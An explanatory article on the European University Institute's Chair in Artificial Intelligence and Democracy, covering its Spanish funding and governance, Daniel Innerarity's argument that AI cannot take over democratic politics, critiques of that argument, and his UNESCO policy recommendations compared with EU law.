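# Daniel Innerarity's Chair in Artificial Intelligence and Democracy at the European University Institute

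## How the chair was created, funded and given its research question

The Chair in Artificial Intelligence and Democracy is a research and teaching programme at the European University Institute (EUI), an international postgraduate and research institute in Florence for the social sciences and humanities. The Spanish government, the EUI and a Basque research centre founded it in 2021. Spain paid for it with money from NextGenerationEU, the European Union's recovery fund after the COVID-19 pandemic. It examines how democratic politics changes as software takes over more decision-making. Its first holder is the Spanish political philosopher Daniel Innerarity.

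At the University of the Basque Country, Innerarity holds a professorship in political and social philosophy and works as a researcher for Ikerbasque, the Basque foundation for science. He directs the Institute of Democratic Governance (Globernance) in San Sebastián and is a part-time professor in Florence, according to *Daniel Innerarity*, his European University Institute staff profile. He came to the chair from political philosophy, not computing. The books listed in *Biografía de Daniel Innerarity*, on his website, deal with knowledge, global risks, Europe and the complexity of modern government. They include *Una teoría de la democracia compleja* (2019), later published in English as *A Theory of Complex Democracy*. He writes regularly for *El País* and *La Vanguardia*, and in 2022 he received Spain's National Research Prize in the humanities.

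European states set up the EUI, an international organisation, by a convention signed in 1972, and Spain joined in 1987. By 2021 the institute had 23 member states and some 1,100 students, researchers and staff. It trains doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, studies European integration and houses the EU's historical archives. The chair belongs to its school of public policy, the Florence School of Transnational Governance (STG), which teaches master's students and runs short courses for officials, diplomats and people from civil society. The founders wanted the philosopher who held the chair to have contact with civil servants. The school was still young when the chair arrived, and its first 33 master's students graduated in June 2022, according to the European University Institute's *Relive the STG 2021-2022 Academic Year in 10 Steps*.

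### The agreement of 2021

Three people signed the founding agreement on 31 May 2021: Carme Artigas for Spain's Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), Juan José Álvarez Rubio for Globernance and Renaud Dehousse for the EUI. Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, published the text on 15 June as *Resolución de 7 de junio de 2021* (2021). A week later, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation announced the chair to the press in *The Government promotes the creation of a chair of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It presented the chair as the first of several on AI and as part of the government's national AI strategy of December 2020.

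The partners agreed on seminars, research, publications, training, and exchange with universities and think tanks in Europe and Latin America. They also agreed that university students would intern in the Spanish central administration and analyse cases where it might use AI. Each activity depended on outside funding that the partners still had to find, and SEDIA undertook only to consider whether European recovery funds would be suitable.

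The EUI defined and evaluated the research programmes, while SEDIA could suggest topics. A monitoring committee, with two members from each partner, approved the four-year and yearly plans, and every measure in a yearly plan needed indicators of progress and impact. Approval required 80 per cent of the committee, or five of its six members, so the Spanish government, like the EUI and Globernance, could veto a plan if both its members objected. A separate scientific committee, also with two members from each partner, was to give academic guidance and assess the yearly report.

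The agreement did not name a professor. It left the EUI to find a candidate under its ordinary rules for part-time professors and propose that person to its executive committee. The professor chosen, Innerarity, directed one of the three founding partners, and his institute also had two seats on the committee that monitored the chair. The agreement did not forbid this, and his record made him an obvious candidate. But the partners' committees were therefore not fully independent when they judged the chair's work.

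### The grant and what Spain expected for it

On 5 October 2021 the Spanish cabinet approved a grant of €1,395,000 to the EUI, spread evenly over four academic years from 2021/2022 to 2024/2025. The terms are in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 857/2021, de 5 de octubre* (2021).

| Item | Per year (€) | Four years (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Senior professor | 90,000 | 360,000 |
| Two postdoctoral posts | 90,000 | 360,000 |
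| Research activities (conferences, training, visiting experts) | 75,000 | 300,000 |
| Support and logistics | 69,750 | 279,000 |
| Part-time secretary | 24,000 | 96,000 |
| **Total** | **348,750** | **1,395,000** |

The budget was for a small group of scholars who would write, teach and bring people together. Nearly three fifths of the money was for salaries. The amount for support and logistics is exactly a quarter of the other four lines combined, which looks more like a flat rate for overheads than a list of costed items. The budget has no separate line for collecting data.

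The government awarded the grant directly, without inviting other institutions to compete. Spanish law allows this as an exception when the public interest is clear and an open call would be difficult. The government argued that no consultancy could supply solid studies or experience on AI's effects on democracy, because none existed, and that the EUI was the only body with enough capacity and competence to do the work.

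These reasons are hard to reconcile. If nobody had real experience in the field, it is hard to see how the government knew that only one institution was competent in it. The founding agreement had also called for a scientific committee of six people of recognised standing in AI and democracy, which implies that such people could be found. The government also gave a better justification, which was that the partnership already existed. The three institutions had divided the work among themselves in May, and the grant funded it. That explains why the EUI received the grant, but not why the government originally chose its partners without a competition.

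In return, Spain expected research and teaching with practical uses. The work was meant to give public authorities a criterion for measuring how adopting AI affects democratic processes, to help Spain take part in international regulation, and to support public policies that promote AI within a democratic framework. The government also warned that, without the grant, democratic processes might be left unprotected against threats from AI, which was a large claim for a programme with one part-time professor and two postdoctoral researchers.

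The EUI was to receive the whole sum in one advance payment, without providing a guarantee. After the last academic year, it had to submit its yearly reports on the chair, a list of expenses by category and an auditor's report, and return any unspent money. It could not combine the grant with other funding for the same purpose, so the chair had a single source of income.

The chair's first official activity was a two-day policy dialogue in June 2022, ten months into the four years. The School introduced the chair and its priorities to an invited group of academics, officials and civil society representatives.

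### Automated decisions and the chair's question

Two terms recur throughout the chair's later work. An automated decision system is software that makes or prepares decisions about people by applying rules or learned patterns to data. Algorithmic governance is the use of such systems to carry out government tasks. In *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, a Universitat Oberta de Catalunya interview about his book on AI, Innerarity includes a motive in his own definition of algorithmic governance, saying that governments turn to algorithms to manage complexity that is beyond human beings.

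For example, when a family applies for a benefit, the simplest software compares the family's income with the legal limit and decides whether to pay. A more ambitious system learns from past applications which features tend to go with fraud, scores each new application, and passes those above a certain score to an official. The official then makes the decision, but an official with a few hundred files to clear may do little more than confirm the score.

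Innerarity gives an example of this kind from the Netherlands. He says in the interview that some migrants who spoke poor Dutch made a mistake, an algorithm classified it as fraud, and the benefits system rejected them. He argues that a person would have understood at once on seeing that the applicants could not communicate in Dutch.

He uses the example to make a point about common sense, but it also raises a political problem. Somebody had to decide which features would count as signs of fraud, and how many honest families the state was willing to suspect in order to catch the dishonest ones. Parliaments argue over such choices about whom to burden and whom to protect, but in an automated system they can become technical settings that no elected official has discussed.

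The chair's central question is where political decisions belong once much of government relies on AI. On its page about the chair, the European University Institute describes the challenge as conceptual "rather than normative". A normative inquiry asks what AI should be allowed to do, and codes of ethics answer with principles such as fairness or human responsibility. A conceptual inquiry asks what the words in those principles mean. The chair's list of concepts that need rethinking includes subject, action, responsibility, knowledge and work. For example, a benefits office might require a human being to be responsible for every refusal, but the official who signs a refusal may not know why the software gave the family a high score. The rule has little effect until someone works out what responsibility means for that official.

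The chair therefore has two aims. The first is a theory of democratic decision-making when AI stands between citizens and officials and the choices they make. The second is what it calls a critical theory of automatic reason, presumably an account of what automated reasoning can and cannot do. The chair calls for a political philosophy of AI because, in its view, neither engineering nor codes of ethics can supply these theories.

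On the same page, the chair contrasts this programme with two popular attitudes. Enthusiasts expect technology to solve the problems that the old politics could not, and even to stand in for weak or absent governments. Pessimists believe that technology has already taken control of social processes from politics and made political decisions less democratic. The chair attributes both technophilia and technophobia to ignorance about what is coming and to a shared belief that technology can replace politics, which only the enthusiasts welcome.

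This is a useful starting point, but it oversimplifies the range of opinion. Many critics of automated government worry that software makes particular decisions worse or harder to contest, as in the Dutch case, but don't believe it could replace politics. Their worry still applies even if the chair is right that politics is irreplaceable. So the claim needs its own argument, which Innerarity has since made at length.

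The chair's aim also differed from what Spain said it was funding. The government wanted a criterion that authorities could use to measure AI's effect on democratic processes, while the chair promised a theory. The two are compatible, and the theory arguably has to come first, because nobody can measure damage to democratic decision-making without defining a democratic decision. But someone still has to turn that definition into questions that a ministry could answer with evidence about, for example, a benefits system, and neither the budget nor the chair's stated priorities provide for that step. The priorities are policy dialogues, research and publications, public events, executive training and REDemocracIA, the Ibero-American network on democracy and AI that the chair launched in October 2022. The same programme also produced advice to public bodies, including a report for UNESCO.

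### The people, and where the chair stands now

Besides Innerarity, the small team listed by the EUI includes two research fellows, Marta Cantero Gamito and Júlia Pareto Boada, matching the two postdoctoral posts in the grant. Lucía Bosoer is project associate, Stefania Milan is research associate, and the sociologist of science Helga Nowotny is senior fellow.

The advisory board has six members, the number the founding agreement set for the scientific committee. They are Amparo Alonso Betanzos of the University of A Coruña, Sofia Näsström of Uppsala, Helen Margetts of Mansfield College, Oxford, Piergiorgio Donatelli of the Sapienza in Rome, Stephan Lessenich of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, and Emilia Gómez Gutiérrez of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Lessenich's institute is the historic home of critical theory, which the chair's second aim echoes.

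It is harder to establish whether the chair still exists as a funded programme. Under the 2021 terms, it should have ended in summer 2025. The grant ran until 31 August 2025, the end of the academic year. The founding agreement also lasted four years and would lapse unless all three partners agreed to extend it, by at most four more years. The EUI was to prepare a plan for keeping the chair going over ten years, to begin in the fourth year if the partners wished.

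The chair hosted a policy dialogue on 19 and 20 May 2025, which the European University Institute announced in *Empowering People in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. In mid-July Innerarity directed a summer course in San Sebastián, which UIK, the summer-course programme of the University of the Basque Country, advertised as a collaboration with the chair. On 29 July, a month before the funding was due to end, the Spanish government amended the grant through *Real Decreto 688/2025, de 29 de julio* (2025), published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado. The original decree allowed for a longer spending period, and the amendment's timing suggests, but does not confirm, that the government granted one. No extension of the founding agreement, second grant or closing report has been found.

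Innerarity has continued to use the title. He spoke under it twice in three days in early February 2026. SIPEIA's *Book of Abstracts* (2026) lists him as a speaker at a conference in Rome, and the University of Macerata's *AI and Democracy* lists him at a seminar on 4 February. His EUI profile still gave the title in March 2026, and his own website in July. This is good evidence that he still holds the chair but weak evidence of anything more, because event organisers normally copy a speaker's biography and institutions are slow to update staff pages.

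The chair's own pages suggest otherwise. The EUI gives its timeline as "2021-2025". The chair's news page, *Highlights*, includes an activity report from November 2024 and was last updated on 4 March 2025, when it still listed a lecture from that January as upcoming. The original decree required the EUI to send the ministry its final accounts by 31 November 2025, a date that does not exist. If the EUI has submitted them, neither it nor the ministry appears to have made them public.

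## The argument that AI cannot take over democratic politics

Innerarity made his main case that politics is irreplaceable in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023), a five-page paper in *AI & Society*. He submitted it in July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it reflects the AI of that time. He challenges the belief that technology can replace politics, which the chair attributes to both enthusiasts and pessimists. Both groups expect better data or more computing power to make this possible one day. Innerarity argues that progress will not remove the main obstacle, because the obstacle is the kind of decision that politics involves.

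### A limit of ability

He calls this limit "less normative than epistemological". An epistemological limit concerns what machines are able to know and judge, so a parliament cannot repeal it as it could a normative limit, such as a law barring software from sentencing prisoners.

Innerarity grants that an AI takeover of politics "could happen factually", since governments may give AI tasks for which it is not competent. But he argues that AI would not have taken over by being the better judge, and that bad decisions on central political questions would follow. The paper's thesis is therefore that AI cannot take over politics and do it well. This is a weaker claim than the title and the word "impossible" suggest, and it does not show that democracy is safe.

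Innerarity bases the argument on how algorithms work. In his account, an algorithm takes predefined inputs, separates them from their context and applies rules to them. Even when it works with probabilities, its final output is a yes or a no. This suits problems with clear categories and plenty of data.

Innerarity argues that political problems are ambiguous because people disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. One party might see homelessness as a shortage of houses and another as a failure of mental health care, and each would collect different data. Software cannot go beyond the problem it has been given and work out what is relevant. Innerarity links this limitation to the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969.

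Political problems are also contingent, meaning that things could always be otherwise and no fact settles what to do. A government can gather all the evidence, consult every expert and still lack a conclusive reason to choose one option. Somebody then has to decide, however much data there is.

Innerarity thinks people are unusually good at reading context and making tolerable decisions with little information. He regards many human biases as shortcuts that helped our ancestors when information was scarce. Democratic institutions build on the same ability. In his words, "Democracy exists because of not knowing." Opposition, free criticism and changes of government protect a society against error when nobody can be sure of the answer.

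He put the division of labour more simply in a lecture in early 2024 at ECLAC, the United Nations economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. He said that machines decide well when they have a lot of data, clear inputs and outputs, binary solutions and a stable context, and that people have to decide when those conditions are missing. By that test, software could do much of a tax office's routine work, but could not settle a parliament's argument over the budget.

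The 2023 paper also contains a second argument, which does not fit the label "epistemological". Innerarity writes that even if automation could take control of the whole decision process, a democracy owes its legitimacy to popular authorisation and not to the quality of its decisions. He describes his case for democracy as normative. Because this argument concerns who is entitled to decide, it would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, and it can succeed even if the argument about ability fails.

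### Who sets the goal

A year later, Innerarity supplied the steps between these two arguments in the fourth chapter of his UNESCO report, *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024). He says that algorithms work toward goals somebody has already chosen and do little to help choose them, while democratic politics has to decide what the goals should be.

An invented example shows how much the goal matters. A city has ten districts with equal populations, and everyone's commute takes 30 minutes. The transport department has two plans and can afford only one.

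| Commute in minutes | Nine districts | Tenth district | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Plan A | 26 | 36 | 27 | 36 |
| Plan B | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |

A system set to minimise the mean commute selects plan A, while one set to minimise the longest commute selects plan B. Both calculations are correct and use the same travel data. Nothing in the data shows which instruction is right, and measuring the journeys more precisely would not change that.

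A compromise, such as scoring each plan by a weighted average of the mean and the longest commute, still requires somebody to choose the weights. Plan A wins if the longest commute carries less than a ninth of the weight, and plan B wins if it carries more. In a real system, that weight could be a number in a settings file.

A referendum would not find the right answer in the data either. If everyone voted for the plan that gave them the shorter journey, plan A would win by nine districts to one, and the tenth district could still call the result unfair. But the city would have authorised the plan by vote, and the losers could campaign to change it.

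Innerarity gives a real example of the same kind in *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica* (2024), an article for a Barcelona foreign affairs journal. New York's system for assigning pupils to schools, he explains, can satisfy as many individual preferences as possible or aim for a balanced social mix in each school. There are good reasons for both goals, and people disagree about how far to trade one against the other. He concludes that the city needs a political debate that involves the families affected.

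Choosing goals and pursuing them are harder to separate than this suggests. Residents might discover that they care about the tenth district only when they see its 36-minute commute in a computer model. Software that shows the consequences of a choice can therefore help people form their goals. Innerarity accepts something close to this when he says that ends and means condition each other, but he does not revise his claim that algorithms are of little help with ends.

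Innerarity next argues that prediction relies on the future repeating the past, because predictive systems extend regularities found in past behaviour. If the tenth district has never had a railway station, its residents' travel records contain no train journeys and so show no demand for a station. In the UNESCO report, he calls such algorithms "very conservative" and objects that history's largest changes came from breaking with the past. This is a good reason not to treat a forecast as a mandate, but a weaker objection to forecasting itself, since planners can also model a railway that nobody has yet used.

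He applies the same reasoning to preferences. Online shops infer what customers want from their behaviour, and a government could try the same with citizens. But a resident who drives to work every day may still vote for a city centre without cars. Her vote expresses what she wants the city to become, which may differ from how she copes with it now. Innerarity says algorithmic governance replaces explicit political will with the implicit will of the consumer. He admits that voters and politicians are often less reflective than this contrast implies.

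The chapter's last requirement is repoliticisation, which means that people must always be able to reopen a settled goal, priority or method. If the city adopts plan A, the tenth district must be able to appeal against the decision to minimise the mean, not just against errors in the calculation.

### The book and the "democracy of recommendations"

Innerarity restated the argument in *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (first edition March 2025), which he wrote mostly while holding the chair. Its final chapter has nearly the same section headings as the 2023 paper. The arrival of generative AI had not changed his thesis, and Eguzki Urteaga's 2026 academic review, *Reseña de Innerarity, D. (2025). Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*, quotes him as still holding that AI is simply not capable of some things.

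The introduction to the book considers three responses to the growing delegation of decisions to AI: a moratorium, codes of ethics and political critique. Innerarity rejects the six-month pause that scientists and technology executives proposed in a 2023 open letter, asking how six months could be enough to remove the danger if it was so grave. He finds codes of ethics too weak. A search engine could pass an ethical test by being transparent and free of discrimination, while one private company still controlled access to public information. He chooses political critique because it deals with that concentration of power.

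In the book, Innerarity also argues against what he calls a "democracy of recommendations". He defines this in the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya interview as applying recommendation systems like Amazon's to politics, so that the government infers what people "really" want from their digital traces. Innerarity thinks that people weigh their preferences, and sometimes discover them, by arguing with others. What people want, he says in the interview, "depends on what they say they want, not on what we infer." Urteaga reports that Innerarity does grant in the book that such systems seem democratic, because they suggest and do not impose.

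This makes more sense as a claim about authority than as one about psychology. A doctor may correctly predict that a patient would agree to an operation, but she still has to ask. The psychological claim is doubtful, because people misreport their wishes and change their minds. Innerarity calls the democracy of recommendations "more utopian" than algorithmic governance, so for now he is arguing against a possibility, not an existing system.

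In the same interview he says that the fundamental difference between human and artificial intelligence is common sense, by which he means the ability to grasp a situation and fill in missing information. He says machines lack it and "everything has to be spelled out for them." This is the plainest version of his claim about ability and the easiest to test.

### How the claim about ability has aged

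This is wrong as a description of AI in 2026. Language models do not need everything spelled out. People routinely give them vague and incomplete instructions, and the models fill in much of what is missing, though they make mistakes in doing so.

Several details in the 2023 paper are dated in the same way. The contrast between a child who can recognise a cat after seeing two pictures and a machine that needs an enormous number has little relevance to models that can learn a new task from a few examples. The frame problem arose for systems that reasoned in formal logic, and today's models can identify what is relevant, though imperfectly, without a programmer listing it. The complaint about binary answers was never strong, since parliamentary votes also end in a yes or a no. A fraud model can give a probability of 63 per cent, and officials choose the cut-off that turns it into a yes or a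 no.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports on a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic also tested whether its model Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing a next step means working out what matters in an unclear situation, which Innerarity thought machines could not do.

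Research is still an easier case than politics, because the people involved usually agree on what they are trying to find out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which looks more favourable to Innerarity, analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with its coding tool. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. That is close to Innerarity's division between goals and means. But the study shows how people use the tool, not what it could do if they asked it to plan.

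Innerarity's defence in the 2023 paper is that the limit holds for the technology "whatever its evolutionary state". That claim needs an argument that covers every future system, but his evidence comes mostly from software that follows fixed rules or sorts things into categories. He was more careful in the UNESCO report, where he describes his views as open to revision as the technology changes.

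Innerarity's points about context, common sense, scarce data and relevance depend on what machines can do. They were reasonable generalisations in 2022, but they get weaker as models improve. His point about contingency holds up better. A more capable system might answer every objection to plan B, but if residents disagree about what they owe the tenth district, it has not found a fact that ends the disagreement. People who believe that moral questions have correct answers might reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find them. To answer them, Innerarity needs his argument about authorisation, which does not depend on what machines can do.

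Innerarity seems to have moved in this direction himself. In his December 2024 article, he concludes that the ultimate argument for democracy is "decisional" and not epistemic, because citizens have the right to decide, whether they use it well or badly. He argues that algorithmic governance can be democratic only if the people have expressly authorised its goals and procedures in a political act. This is a better argument than the one in the title of the 2023 paper, but it concerns what machines should not do without permission rather than what they cannot do. It also leaves open that a people might give that permission, as long as they could later withdraw it.

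### Machines that ask first

Innerarity's criticism of recommendation systems applies to software that watches what people do, but a better system could ask them what they think. In the invented city, it could show thousands of residents both plans, answer their questions, put them in touch with people from the tenth district and record what they thought afterwards. If most said they would accept a slightly longer commute to spare that district, the system would have their considered and explicit views, and Innerarity could no longer complain that it had treated them as consumers.

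Governments already use simpler tools of this kind. Micah Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes Polis, which finds clusters of agreement in large groups, and vTaiwan, which has used Polis to inform government action. Engaged California, a state programme, first dealt with rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires of 2025. In Fort Collins, Colorado, AI helped the city work through more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. Weinberg thinks AI can ease the trade-off that organisers of citizens' assemblies have usually faced between a good discussion among dozens of people and a shallow one among thousands.

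Weinberg also warns that automated summaries tend to lose unusual views and make people sound more united than they were. He imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of them about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, which a summary merges into a general category or leaves out. The residents could not easily tell that this had happened. Better design might fix some of this, but public bodies mostly lack the staff to check the tools they buy. Weinberg also sees a deeper conflict between processing comments quickly and giving people time to reflect.

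Innerarity does not oppose such uses. The UNESCO report says that AI can improve our understanding of social preferences. He objects to treating the result as a decision. In *Justicia algorítmica y autodeterminación deliberativa* (2023), he argues that a society with several ideas of justice cannot reconcile them by adding up preferences and needs political commitments. This argument counts against a system that chooses plan B for the residents, but not against one that informs them before they vote.

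Innerarity's own standard is also hard to meet. When the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya interviewer suggested that deliberative democracy might be a necessary fiction, he agreed. He said he did not really know how to achieve it, but valued it as a limit on merely adding up interests. It is therefore fairer and more useful to compare AI-supported deliberation with the consultations that governments run now than with an ideal that no parliament reaches. In those consultations, officials also lose minority views, and nobody can easily check their summaries.

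### Power that passes without a takeover

Another objection is that machines can weaken politics even though they cannot replace it. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher sets aside the idea of computers seizing power. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so shape and restrict what people can do within it, even if they all remain in their posts.

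Danaher argues that a legitimate public decision procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces the scope for both. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy, even if the systems produce better results, and warns that the threat "can sneak up on us." Good results make the problem worse, because they are why governments adopt the systems.

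He illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where software places goods wherever there is free shelf space. This makes storage more efficient, but workers can no longer find anything without the software's directions. They know what the system is for but cannot follow how it works. The same could happen in a city. Its council might properly vote for plan A and let software adjust the bus routes every night. Ten years later, other systems would depend on those routes, and no official could explain why the tenth district had lost its bus. The council could still legally reopen the decision, but it might no longer know what to change.

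Danaher does not think governments should simply dismantle such systems. They can help catch tax evaders, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. He also doubts that any single remedy, including human review, would be enough to preserve participation.

Innerarity cites Danaher in the UNESCO report and in the 2024 article, but only on the spread of algorithmic government. He does not answer the argument directly, and he largely agrees with it. If citizens cannot supervise or control algorithmic decisions in some way, Innerarity writes, nobody can call the result self-government. He comes closest to a reply in the interview, where he proposes distinguishing types of opacity and demanding the right level of transparency for each. The book names three types: intentional, objective and emergent. A legislature can deal with intentional secrecy by changing the law on trade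 secrets. It has less control over the other sources of opacity Danaher describes, which are models that nobody can fully interpret and layers of software that interact in ways no single person follows.

Another worry is that people, rather than machines, will take power. A contributor to a volume from the European think tank FEPS (2026) warns of an AI dictatorship that needs only "an alliance of super-rich companies with super-powerful states", not superintelligence. An epistemic limit does not protect against this, because people who want power may not care whether their software makes good political decisions. The 2023 paper calls the fear of an AI takeover "manifestly exaggerated", but that judgement holds only for the fear that machines will prove better at politics than we are. Innerarity has since said in the interview that he would not be surprised if those with technological power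 dreamed of imposing a democracy of recommendations.

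## Policy advice for UNESCO and for Europe

Members of the chair's team also wrote for the people who make and apply rules. Between 2022 and 2025, their advice became more specific, and they became less confident that rules alone would be enough.

*Neither fish nor fowl* (2022), a policy brief by Bosoer, Cantero Gamito, Ioannis Galariotis and Innerarity, asks whether AI could solve political problems with less bias than people do. It appeared in a School series that gives policymakers short summaries of a problem and their options. The abstract calls it unwise to reject or fear AI's contribution to politics outright. It adds that politics means deciding amid ambiguity and contingency, a point Innerarity developed in his 2023 paper. The brief proposes democratising AI as the solution.

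That word could mean that a government gives more people access to AI, consults citizens before it buys a system, or brings the companies that build AI under public control. Each policy would need different laws, and the abstract does not specify which is meant.

### A report for UNESCO's member states

In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. UNESCO later commissioned Innerarity to assess how AI was affecting democracy. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* in collaboration with the chair and Globernance. UNESCO published it with its Montevideo office and the Latin American Council of Social Sciences in 2024, when, according to the foreword, half the world's population was preparing to vote.

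The report builds on the 2021 Recommendation without testing it. Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for the social and human sciences, wrote the foreword. Innerarity credits her, Cantero Gamito, Bosoer and five others with expert comments, and five of his footnotes cite an article she wrote on the Recommendation. None of this is improper in a commissioned report, but UNESCO's backing for the conclusions is therefore not an independent endorsement.

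Innerarity begins with public debate, where he thinks much of the harm comes from the digital environment itself. Ideas spread unchecked, the amount of news and opinion confuses people, anonymity makes them less responsible, and systems open to everyone are often easy to hack. People who worry about online manipulation often look for a culprit, such as someone running bots before an election, and he accepts that such campaigns exist.

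Platforms add to this by controlling access and influencing what people see through their recommendation algorithms, even though they present themselves as neutral intermediaries. If an algorithm in the invented city with ten districts favours posts that attract many replies, an insulting post about the tenth district's buses will do well whether a bot or an angry neighbour wrote it. Deleting the bot doesn't change how the algorithm ranks posts, so the neighbour's post will still rise.

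Innerarity asks platforms to disclose how their algorithms sort information, suggest posts and assess sponsored content. This is a modest remedy for the problem he diagnoses, because if the ranking rule does the damage, publishing it helps only if somebody can make the platform change it. The chapter also gives no measurements of how much platforms polarise people, and its passage on hate speech relies on Ramos's article. The diagnosis has become common, however. CETEP's *Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* (2026), a brief on European legislation, also treats the problem as a structural change in online information rather than a series of false claims.

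Innerarity thinks fact-checking has limits for a related reason: public conversation depends less on objective facts than on how people interpret them. A fact-checker can confirm that plan A would add six minutes to the tenth district's commute, but cannot determine whether that is unfair. In his recommendations, however, Innerarity writes that fact-checking institutions "have proven effective" in reducing the impact of harmful rhetoric. He does not explain how the two claims fit together, though both could be true if fact-checkers limit the damage from plain lies but cannot settle disagreements about values.

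### Who gains from data

In the next chapter, on power over data, Innerarity divides people into those who generate data, those who have the resources to store it, and those who know how to exploit it. The last group is the smallest and most privileged, and it sets the rules for how everyone else takes part.

In the invented city, passengers generate travel records whenever they tap their cards. The bus company stores the records, and a contractor uses them to build the model that forecasts demand. Even if the contractor owns none of the data, the council depends on the contractor to interpret it.

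Innerarity argues that data is never politically neutral, because somebody decides what to collect, and the available information then shapes which problems a government notices. If a transport company records only completed journeys, a council that relies on its data won't see the people who gave up waiting. He concludes that citizens should be able to challenge the claim that data represents them, just as they can challenge a politician who claims to represent them.

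His main remedy is to treat data as a public good, managed more like a common resource than private property. He suggests using sandboxes, which are controlled settings for trying out new technology, and data lakes, which are large shared stores of raw data.

Innerarity himself points out that few people have the skills or resources to use a public database, so open data might disappoint. If the city published its travel records, the contractor could download them at once, while a residents' association in the tenth district might not know how to use them. Open data would weaken the bus company's position and could strengthen the contractor's. To help the residents, the city would also have to pay for analysts to work for them, which Innerarity does not propose.

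The same chapter says that society may need to stop or reject some uses of technology. This is one of its strongest points, but the recommendations contain no procedure for stopping or rejecting them.

### What the report asks governments to do

The recommendations come under nine headings and address mainly UNESCO's member states. The six below are the easiest to compare with law.

| Recommendation | Who should act | Means |
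|---|---|---|
| Oversight before deployment | Lawmakers, by implication | Independent oversight mechanisms, with no stated powers |
| Audits and contestable decisions | Public agencies, company ethics committees, civil society groups | Audits of algorithms, with no new appeal procedure |
| Data as a public good | Member states, within their powers | Regulation of data ownership and use, sandboxes, data lakes |
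| Labels on AI-generated content | States | A requirement to identify it, plus codes of practice for companies |
| Committees for the future | Parliaments | Forward-looking work to stop AI rules becoming obsolete |
| Global standards | Member states | UNESCO's existing assessment tools, with no treaty or negotiating forum |

Innerarity's most concrete proposals are those for labels and parliamentary committees, because he says who could act and what they could do. Finland's parliament set up a committee for the future in 1993, and another parliament could do the same next year. For audits, he names plausible bodies but treats very different ones alike. A public agency can have legal power to demand a company's records, while a civil society group usually has to ask for them, and an ethics committee answers to the company that appointed it. He does not say who could order an audit or what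 would happen if a system failed one.

For appeals, he refers to UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation, which includes guidelines on how affected people can seek redress. It also provides for an independent AI ethics officer and two assessment tools, one for a country's readiness and one for a system's ethical impact. These instruments are practical, but they existed before he wrote.

Innerarity gives two reasons for oversight before deployment. Large companies can usually pay fines quickly, whatever the amount, and the damage is often hard or impossible to undo once a technology is in use. The argument about fines is the weaker one, because a legislature can raise them. The argument about damage applies more strongly to elections, which a country can rarely rerun, than to welfare benefits, which an office can pay later to a family it wrongly refused.

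Inspectors who check a system before launch can look only for harms that somebody has foreseen. Innerarity notes that early drafts of the European AI Act overlooked generative AI. Oversight therefore has to continue after launch, and he mentions agencies that would supervise the different phases of a technology. Demos Helsinki (2026), a Finnish think tank, wants safeguards to begin earlier as well. It warns that governments otherwise leave design choices to private companies with little accountability, long before a system reaches the public.

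Innerarity recommends that member states ensure a "balanced and preventive narrative" about AI, so that citizens understand it and feel protected by their authorities. In a country with a free press, this could mean a public information campaign. But UNESCO's members include authoritarian governments, which could cite the recommendation to silence critics of their surveillance systems. Since the report is about democracy, it should have specified who may contradict the official narrative.

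### How European law compares

The European Union already has binding rules on several of these subjects in its AI Act, which was adopted in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since February 2025, the Act has banned certain uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring. It therefore provides a power to reject technologies, which Innerarity's recommendations do not include. Under the 2024 text, most remaining duties, including those for "high-risk" systems, start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying many of the high-risk duties until as late as December 2027, so the dates may differ in the Act as amended.

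Under the Act, software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits is high-risk. Before selling it, its maker must assess whether it meets the legal requirements. A public body must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and notify the supervising authority of the result. This oversight comes before deployment, but it is mostly self-assessment. Innerarity asked for independent mechanisms, and in most cases the Act does not require an outside body to approve the system.

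The right to contest a decision has a longer legal history. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, has restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects since 2018. Where it allows them under a contract or with consent, people can demand human intervention and contest the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. A fraud score may therefore still fall under the rule when an official merely confirms it. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision.

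These rights protect someone who objects to a decision about their own case, but they would not help residents of the tenth district who objected to the instruction to minimise the mean commute. Innerarity's idea of repoliticisation requires the latter kind of challenge, which people must for now pursue through elections, councils and campaigns. His theory could add to existing law here, but he does not turn it into a procedure.

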